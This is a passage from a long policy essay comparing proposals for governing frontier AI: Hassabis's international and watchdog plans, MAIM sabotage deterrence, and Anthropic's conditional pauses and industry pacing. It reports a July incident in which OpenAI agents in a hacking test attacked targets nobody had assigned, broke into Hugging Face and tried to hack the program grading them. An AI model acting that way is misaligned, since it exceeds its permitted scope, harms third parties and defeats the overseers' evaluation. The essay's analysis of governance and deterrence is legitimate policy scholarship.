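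Openness is another difficulty. CERN publishes its results, and other countries cannot do much harm with measurements of the Higgs boson. A published recipe for AGI would let anyone with enough chips build it, including states that had refused to join. A joint AGI project would therefore need strict secrecy, but researchers from many countries would have to share the secrets, and some would probably work for rival governments. Members could keep the weights on common servers and allow only supervised use. But the host country could seize the servers, while CERN's hosts have little reason to seize a collider.

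A treaty would not bind a state that stayed out. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. The members of an AGI project could cut such a state off from chips or threaten it, but they would then be acting much like Amodei's coalition, with more members. Hassabis has not said whether he would want them to do either.

### Google's conduct

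Hassabis's wish to share the last steps with others has not determined what Google does. According to Perrigo, Hassabis extracted a pledge when he joined Google that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military purposes or weapons. Ten years later the pledge was gone, and Google was selling its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the American and Israeli militaries. Hassabis denied that he had compromised, telling Perrigo that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not win out, and that companies therefore needed to work with governments.

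DeepMind's founders also tried for years to gain more independence from Google because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks, which shows that the decision was not Hassabis's to make. Still, the attempt supports his claim that he never wanted one company to own AGI, although OpenAI's founders had feared he would become an AGI dictator.

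He now has less authority over Google's AI than when he first made these proposals. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, links his departure as chief executive in August to a restructuring that followed model delays and a series of prominent departures. He became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero". According to Business Standard, Kavukcuoglu said that AI models are increasingly helping to build their successors, but that people would continue to oversee the process.

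This is compatible with Hassabis's answer at Davos, since he offered to stop only if everyone else did. A company that stopped alone would also lose its influence over any later agreement. But Google could show that it means to cooperate without giving up its place in the race, for example by promising not to deploy a model that failed an independent test, even while the tests were voluntary. Hassabis's framework would eventually require this of Google, but does not commit it to doing so now.

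### Responses since July

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Altman and Elon Musk all praised the plan within days. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the watchdog to be operating "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Amodei agreed that the government should regulate frontier AI, but preferred a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with its own legal power to block unsafe models.

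The companies also had a practical motive. After the Commerce Department's order in June, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the return of its two models, with no established procedure to follow. Published tests would make such decisions more predictable. But TechCentral points out that the government would keep its power over exports under Hassabis's proposed watchdog, so it could still issue a sudden order against a model that had passed every test.

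At first the White House seemed receptive. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, described a similar proposal Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, opposed government approval of models. He blamed a strong new Chinese model, Kimi K3, on America "tying itself in knots". The administration then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the effort stalled.

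The White House accord of September addresses some of the same issues but leaves enforcement to the companies. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a committee of each company's board would review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems. In early December there was still no public sign of a standards body with the power to keep a model off the market.

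Critics of the FINRA model mostly doubt its independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The problem could be worse in AI, because FINRA has thousands of members while the AI body would depend on a handful. The same article warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but argues that it cannot replace public oversight.

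Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected to the voluntary phase. TechCentral quotes him as saying that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". As examples of international standards that worked, he cited those of the Basel committee on banking and the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. Both, he noted, had real penalties for non-compliance. Hassabis's tests would become compulsory later, but that would answer the objection only inside the United States, and Wheeler's examples are international.

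ITPro reports that in June, before Hassabis published his plan, China called for a global AI organisation open to all countries and not led by the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations expects US allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a 2026 book about Hassabis and DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe will have to follow the American lead.

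Hassabis has kept asking for a broader, international framework. In October he called that year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" and said such a framework would eventually be necessary, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Hassabis and Amodei on 28 November. Two days later Burnham said he would seek an agreement on AI among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, when Britain leads it in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for this "Manchester Compact", including human control over AI and checks by independent experts. Trump had already dismissed international guardrails in September, and none of Burnham's four guardrails deals with a country that refuses to sign.

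## Superintelligence Strategy and the threat to sabotage rival projects

Most of these plans leave open what should happen to a country that refuses to hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state trying to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that governments should make this threat clear enough that no state tries.

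None of the three ran a frontier developer at the time. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit he had founded. He still directed it that September, when he also edited the magazine AI Frontiers. Schmidt had been Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and now leads Meta's AI work.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

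"Superintelligence Strategy" calls its idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. A rival that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and everyone may die if it doesn't. Either outcome threatens other states' survival, so the paper predicts that they will disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks's example of a project that would justify this is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help.

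States would escalate gradually, first spying on the rival's projects, then covertly sabotaging training, and then launching open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres would be a last resort, though *Superintelligence Strategy* also mentions wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis notes that escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to back down. To avoid misunderstandings, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain in advance what would provoke them. They also want data centres to be open to inspection and far from cities.

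In Schelling's terms, a threat to sabotage any future recursion is deterrence, and a threat to keep escalating until a rival admits inspectors is compellence. Researchers at RAND called the threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor. But a threat can be both defensive and coercive. The reply is stronger under Wertheimer's moral test. If no state has a right to build something that lets it dominate all the others, threatening to stop a state from building it takes away nothing that state was entitled to.

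*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence of the kind Aschenbrenner predicts, arguing that rivals would try to stop it rather than accept defeat. It favors a rough balance among several powers. Washington has not followed this advice, at least in its language. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), the executive order behind the Genesis Mission compared its task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission applies AI to scientific research and is not a plan to build superintelligence, but Chinese officials might not trust that distinction.

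*Superintelligence Strategy* is not always clear about whether it is predicting sabotage or recommending it. Wildeford and Delaney make this complaint in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and a reader defending MAIM in the comments below their article conceded that the paper could have been clearer. The paper's prediction that states will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them is plausible, but it is harder to show that this would keep the peace.

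### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) summarised the last two in *A Cold War Model for AI*, a Time op-ed that appeared online as *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and others who might misuse it. The United States would treat AI chips more like uranium, by recording where they go, limiting what the most advanced ones can do and shutting down smuggling routes. Competitiveness means making more chips in the United States, which depends heavily on Taiwan for them, and strengthening the supply chains for military technology.

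These parts are hard to reconcile. MAIM works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja list fragile chip supply chains among the weaknesses a hostile state could exploit. Moving chip production to America would remove some of that vulnerability. Developers would also need security good enough to stop terrorists but not good enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. If the United States competed too successfully, it might gain the kind of lead that MAIM is supposed to prevent. By this reasoning, Anthropic's proposed lead of 12 to 24 months could give China a motive for sabotage.

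The op-ed is also more one-sided than the paper. Hendrycks and Schmidt say the United States should expand its cyberattack capabilities and make clear that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". They present MAIM partly as a way to maintain strategic advantage. They acknowledge that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might threaten American projects for the same reasons, but a balance in which each side can stop the other is different from an American advantage.

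### What each side would have to believe

MAIM works only if a state notices a dangerous project early enough to stop it. Suppose an intelligence recursion takes six months to produce a decisive advantage. If spies need two months to recognise it and their government needs one more to act, three months remain for warnings and gradual escalation. If the recursion takes three weeks, it will be over before the spies report it. Abecassis fears something like the second case, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

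For the threat of sabotage to deter a state from racing, the state must also expect to lose by racing. Suppose it would gain if it succeeded, but successful sabotage would leave it worse off than if it had never raced. Racing then has a negative expected payoff only if the chance of sabotage succeeding, multiplied by that loss, exceeds the chance of sabotage failing, multiplied by the gain. The more likely sabotage is to succeed, the smaller the loss needed to deter the state.

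| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Loss needed to deter a race |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than one ninth of the gain |
| 50% | More than the gain |
| 20% | More than four times the gain |

Critics at RAND questioned whether even reliable sabotage would deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. In a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, the critics wrote that stopping voluntarily would leave a state about as badly off as being sabotaged, since it loses its programme either way. If so, a state has almost nothing to lose by trying. This slightly overstates the case, because a state that abandons superintelligence can keep its ordinary AI industry, while an attack on its data centres might damage that industry too. A sabotaged state would also lose whatever it had spent on the race. But small losses will not deter a state that expects to gain world domination or fears that its rival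 is cheating.

Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing deterrence by denial, which persuades an adversary that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that it will suffer even if it succeeds. He thinks sabotage would only delay a determined state, so the threat would have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Punishment would be much more likely to start a war.

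Finally, the racing state must believe that its rival would attack. For example, China's leaders might see a 30% chance that an American project will leave them permanently dominated, and think sabotage would succeed half the time but carry a 10% risk of nuclear war. Attacking would then reduce the chance of domination by 15 percentage points and add 10 points of nuclear risk, which makes sense only if they consider domination at least two thirds as bad as nuclear war. If sabotage succeeded just one time in ten, they would have to consider domination more than three times as bad as nuclear war. American leaders will take the threat seriously only if they think China's leaders see the odds roughly this way.

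### Recognising a dangerous project

AI research becomes automated gradually, whereas a nuclear missile launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because no single step seems to justify an attack. A company could have AI write more of its code each month without any obvious start to recursive self-improvement. Abecassis adds that even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and that better tools can make an existing model more capable after training.

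Recent evidence suggests that such a threshold would be hard to detect from abroad. METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic only roughly, even though it worked inside the company with its cooperation. A foreign intelligence service might steal better documents than METR saw, but it would have to judge whether they were genuine and what they implied about military power. It would also need to know about models that companies had not released.

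Jason Ross Arnold raised the problem of observation in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs increase the danger of conflict. They reply that this is true of a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and regular talks would help. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not make a rival's progress easier to see. But a policy under which states attack when they detect a certain kind of project makes a false alarm more dangerous.

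The proposed way of getting these inspections is also circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand them, but Abecassis objects that the threat already depends on being able to see what the rival is doing. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, but he notes that governments resist such blackmail and that inspections won this way would be hard to trust. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that espionage will be good enough at first and that inspections can develop later. This seems possible while laboratories are poorly protected, but the crucial period may come after they have improved their security.

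Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines need not be precise. Their example is that no country has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly which attack would bring an American nuclear response. But if vague nuclear threats deter cyberattacks, they may also deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, as a reason for China not to attack an American AI project.

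### The limits of sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and laboratory security is weak. Protecting all this would take time and money that a developer could otherwise spend on research, so they argue that a threat of sabotage can slow a rival even if nobody carries it out.

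Critics doubt that the targets will stay so exposed. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might spread training across many sites, hide some of them, and rebuild data centres after an attack. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But stopping a project might only require doing enough damage to the few sites capable of the most advanced work, for as long as other sites could not replace them.

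Past sabotage has had mixed results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists attacks on the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents. Germany never built a bomb, but North Korea did. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both slowed down but neither stopped. He warns that this is a small sample, and players may behave differently from governments, but in his examples sabotage more often causes delay than stops a programme.

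Delay may be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope only to hold off superintelligence for some years while states build a more reliable system of verification. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and say that, unlike MAD, it does not depend on retaliation. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so a campaign that is feasible against Iran may be far too risky against China or the United States.

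*Superintelligence Strategy* also says that sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who did it. A developer whose training runs kept failing might well decide that racing was hopeless. But if it mistook the sabotage for ordinary faults, or blamed the wrong country, it would not know what the attacker wanted it to stop doing. Covert sabotage works best for directly disrupting a rival's work, and the better the attacker hides it, the less useful it is for coercion.

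### Attacking the leader first

MAIM puts the front-runner in danger just when its lead becomes valuable. Katzke and Futerman had warned that an American superintelligence project might provoke a Chinese attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that weaker countries might also attack. A state such as Russia, with little AI of its own, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. The leader therefore has to worry about every hostile state capable of harming it, not only the runner-up.

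Mazarr argues that the threat of sabotage gives the leading state a reason to hurry and to hide its progress, because if it reached superintelligence before its rivals acted, it could then prevent them from attacking. Knowing this, its rivals might attack on weaker evidence. He thinks the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also says MAIM gets the logic of MAD backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, while MAIM relies on each side being ready to strike first.

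Better defences could force a rival to choose between accepting a project and risking a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-driven surveillance may make covert sabotage harder. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, but the front-runner has more reason than anyone else to protect itself and to doubt that others will stay vulnerable.

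Using the risk of an accidental war as part of the threat might answer some of the doubts about its credibility. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls Schelling's image of two adversaries holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but each can make a fire more likely. In the same way, China would not have to threaten war over an American data centre. It could start with a limited cyberattack, and both countries would know that they might lose control of what followed.

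Critics differ on how to respond to the danger. Wildeford and Delaney describe, without endorsing, an option in which the United States hides and protects its AI projects and promises massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train frontier AI. Inspectors can see factories and data centres more easily than software, but the policy would delay many of AI's benefits.

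Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. He combines this with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a society more resistant to disruption, much as Frelinger and Mueller do. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance gives one country control over the other. This fits the small leads of 2026, and he reports that Chinese experts mostly do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. But if a recursion gave one side a large advantage within months, the promise would come under pressure when the other side most needed it.

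Hendrycks and Khoja are less specific about a rival that carries on despite repeated warnings and attacks. They write that other states "could then justifiably consider sober next steps", but do not say what those steps would be. They doubt such steps would be needed, because they expect the earlier pressure to deter any state. Their plan leaves governments to decide whether stopping a project is worth a war.

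### Sabotage in support of an American lead

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI would use sabotage for nearly the opposite purpose. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, published a month after *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe how the United States could gain a "decisive – possibly permanent – advantage" over its adversaries. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators, and researchers and executives at leading AI laboratories.

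The Harrises want any American superintelligence project to be part, from the beginning, of an effort that "disrupts similar projects by adversaries." As AI capabilities that could buy America time became available, the project would use them in further operations. One of its main objectives would be AI-powered ways of denying capabilities to others, although redactions hide what the Harrises have in mind. This sabotage would be meant to help America stay ahead, whereas under MAIM a state attacks to stop anyone from getting too far ahead.

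Several national security professionals told the Harrises that if an American laboratory came close to superintelligence, China might steal what it needed, secretly sabotage the laboratory and have its own companies finish the work. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that states sabotage each other to avoid being dominated, but in this scenario sabotage would let China win the race. Holding back would therefore not protect an American laboratory unless the laboratory also prevented theft.

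The Harrises therefore recommend much stronger security for people, chips and data centres. They are also more willing than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to let the United States alone hold superintelligence. They recognise that this would be an unprecedented concentration of power, and want controls similar to the nuclear chain of command so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. Such controls would do little to reassure China, though they might reassure Americans.

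The interviews are good evidence that people in the industry and the security services take sabotage seriously. They are weaker evidence about how well it would work, because the Harrises withhold many names and details, and specialists in espionage may be especially inclined to see threats. The interviews do not show that laboratory leaders want to attack foreign projects, since the Harrises quote insiders mainly on poor security and how soon superintelligence might arrive.

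### Where laboratory heads stand

No head of a leading AI laboratory appears to have publicly endorsed threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project. Wang comes closest, but he signed the paper before he joined Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, so his signature is not evidence of Meta's policy. In January 2026, Amodei called for democracies to undermine autocracies from within, but he did not name AI projects as targets or make a threat.

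The laboratories would still be directly involved, because a state that followed MAIM would probably attack a company's data centre. An American company might provoke such an attack by automating its research, even if Washington had never decided to seek dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja already cite Amodei's remark that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage" as evidence that companies are planning for a recursion, and Chinese officials could draw the same conclusion from it.

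## Using a lead to slow down: the pacing proposals of 2026

In January 2025 Amodei argued that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable one. Twenty months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on developers to slow down. A front-runner can use its lead for safety work, but each month it pauses shortens that lead by a month.

### What a pause gains

Suppose developer A is four months ahead of developer B, both progress at the same pace, and A is twelve months from a dangerous capability. When somebody first reaches that capability depends on who slows down.

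| What they do | Who gets there first | When |
|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | A, four months before B | Month 12 |
| A pauses for four months | A and B together | Month 16 |
| A pauses for six months | B, two months before A | Month 16 |
| A works at half speed for eight months | A and B together | Month 16 |
| Both pause for six months | A, four months before B | Month 18 |

A's six-month pause delays the dangerous capability by only four months, and the developer that reaches it first may be the less careful one. A developer that pauses alone can't gain more time than its lead, however long it stops. The joint pause gains the full six months, provided every developer outside it is at least six months behind A.

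This may be too pessimistic. If B depends on copying A's models, it will slow down when there is nothing new to copy. The time gained may also be more useful now than before. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

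### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if necessary. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, ended that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

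Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while others carried on with poor safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes commitments aimed at meeting the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, reports a further justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since the declaration could force it to pause.

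These are good arguments against an unconditional promise, but a promise that depends on a significant lead fails in a close race. Suppose Anthropic counted three months as significant and applied the test throughout a pause. With a four-month lead, it could pause for one month before the condition lapsed. With a two-month lead, it would not have to pause, even though developers are most tempted to skip precautions when the race is close. Under OpenAI's Charter, the runner-up should stop competing with a careful leader, and under Anthropic's policy, the leader should stop if it is far enough ahead. When the two companies are a few months apart, both can continue development without breaking either commitment.

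The question may soon become practical. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times, which is close to that threshold, though METR used a different baseline. Beyond the threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong case that even the most powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will meet this standard alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

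### From a conditional promise to a petition

In a February interview with the New York Times, Amodei also discussed a mutual slowdown that both sides could verify. Anthropic developed the idea in June.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* first explains why a slowdown might become necessary. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. Anthropic also regularly tests how much its models can speed up code that trains a small AI. Its best model managed a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People still chose most of the research problems, but Anthropic thought AI might eventually design and train its own successors, which the company calls full recursive self-improvement.

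Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. On its own, it promised only to research verification methods and to bring companies, officials and researchers together to discuss them. It wrote that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wanted.

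Verification is the hard part because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, they use general-purpose equipment, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic also said that an agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides, but it did not propose answers, or a penalty for a developer that refused. If one did refuse, Anthropic's own promise would not apply, so a single holdout near the frontier could release everyone else from pausing.

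Outlook Business collected some hostile reactions. David Sacks complained that Anthropic raced ahead while asking the government to save people from it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, thought Anthropic had no intention of pausing and was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's promise can't disprove his view, because the company gives up nothing until every rival agrees.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon more than 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

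The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. According to a count quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Hardly anyone from Musk's xAI seems to have signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which left it free to continue for now.

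The letter binds no company and does not address developers or countries that refuse to take part. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that its drafters had the regulatory climate in mind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused them of "softpedaling" the danger of extinction. But the vague wording let people sign even if they disagreed about how great the danger was or how soon anyone should act. The letter is strong evidence that many people inside the companies want the option to slow down, but it gives little indication of what they would give up for it.

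Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a belief among the companies that none of them can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic says it would probably stop if everyone else did. If the companies mean what they say, they face what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even if the others stop. Reliable verification could then be enough to end the race.

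### Three steps and "an extra year or two"

Amodei gave two reasons for going further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. An incident in July had also alarmed him. A large group of OpenAI's agents working on a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

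Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its training methods and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says developers could keep training models under this kind of pacing, but they would take long enough to make the models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

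He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. American developers seem unlikely to gain that much time unless China slows down too. If only the American developers slowed down, even all of them together could gain at most their lead over Chinese developers, about six and a half months. To gain a year or two, they would first need the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic asked for in May.

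Amodei also claims that a coordinated slowdown would sacrifice neither companies' commercial advantage nor the American lead. The commercial claim is plausible, since companies that slow down equally keep their places. But the claim about the American lead is true only if China slows down too, either by agreement or because it lacks the chips to keep up its pace.

The heads of three rival companies quickly supported him, but none committed to a slower pace. Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk agreed too, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would do little about Amodei's first concern, because a model kept inside a company can still help build the next one. Hassabis's support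 was consistent with what he had said at Davos.

### Those who stay out

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as preferring regulation of all American frontier developers because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". With penalties behind it, such regulation would legally compel these companies, including Anthropic, to comply.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes his four levels of possible agreement with China, which rise from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modeled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War. If China declined, the United States would continue to deny it chips and chipmaking equipment, but he does not threaten an attack. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's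 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants better protection against theft and distillation, so that China cannot overtake others while they slow down. He would keep the export controls even while pursuing coordination, so if China joined, American development would slow but China would gain no chips.

The New Indian Express' article raises a good objection to the comparison with the arms talks. Satellites can count missiles, but they cannot show what the chips in a data centre are doing. The article cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can measure the frontier at all, though he prefers the idea of pacing to a pause.

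The article also describes a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The model depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. This ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut.

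For example, suppose China's leaders think that sprinting past a paused United States would end in loss of control one time in ten and in victory otherwise. They should sprint unless losing control is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If they put the chance at one in two, they should hold back if losing control is even slightly worse than winning is good. Unlike chip controls, evidence about accidents could change their estimate. The article criticizes Amodei for devoting three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing such evidence with Beijing. Still, chips determine how fast China could sprint, and therefore how long the United States could pause without losing its lead.

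### The antitrust question

Any American developer can legally slow down by itself. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six months, they might break the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Their customers would wait longer for better products, and neither company would risk losing them to the other.

Good intentions might not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that an industry may not defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled.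 That case also concerned an agreement to slow down a technology, but one that would have made people safer.

There are several ways around the antitrust problem. The companies may lobby together for a law that slows all of them, so that they would be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement. Each can also announce its own delay and hope the others follow. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei wants the government's help with forms of coordination that are "legally challenging", including an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the demand for an exemption a ruse and instead propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government is ready to lead.

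Their suspicion is reasonable, because executives who are allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily go on to discuss prices or customers. A slowdown that treats everyone equally would also preserve the current ranking, which benefits the leader. An exemption limited to safety measures, with officials present and an end date, would reduce the risk of collusion but would not address the leader's advantage.

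### The dissenters

Zuckerberg was the most prominent laboratory head to disagree, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter. In mid-September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He has a point, since a company that finds a fault in its model can fix it without waiting for a treaty. But Amodei is worried about the speed of the whole industry, which one company's late release hardly affects.

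Zuckerberg's "Personal Superintelligence" letter of July 2025 may explain some of his resistance. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that would help them pursue their own goals, which he contrasted with a central system that automates all valuable work. If he mainly fears that a few organisations will control AI, he has reason to distrust an agreement in which a few organisations decide how fast it may develop. He acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, but he did not propose a slowdown or any action against rivals.

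Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race for customers and investors is likely to end badly, but he objects to the industry policing itself, particularly under a plan by the head of the company he thinks is winning. The American Conservative's article argues that strict rules would keep new competitors out. It also questions the evaluators' independence and says Anthropic is paying one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

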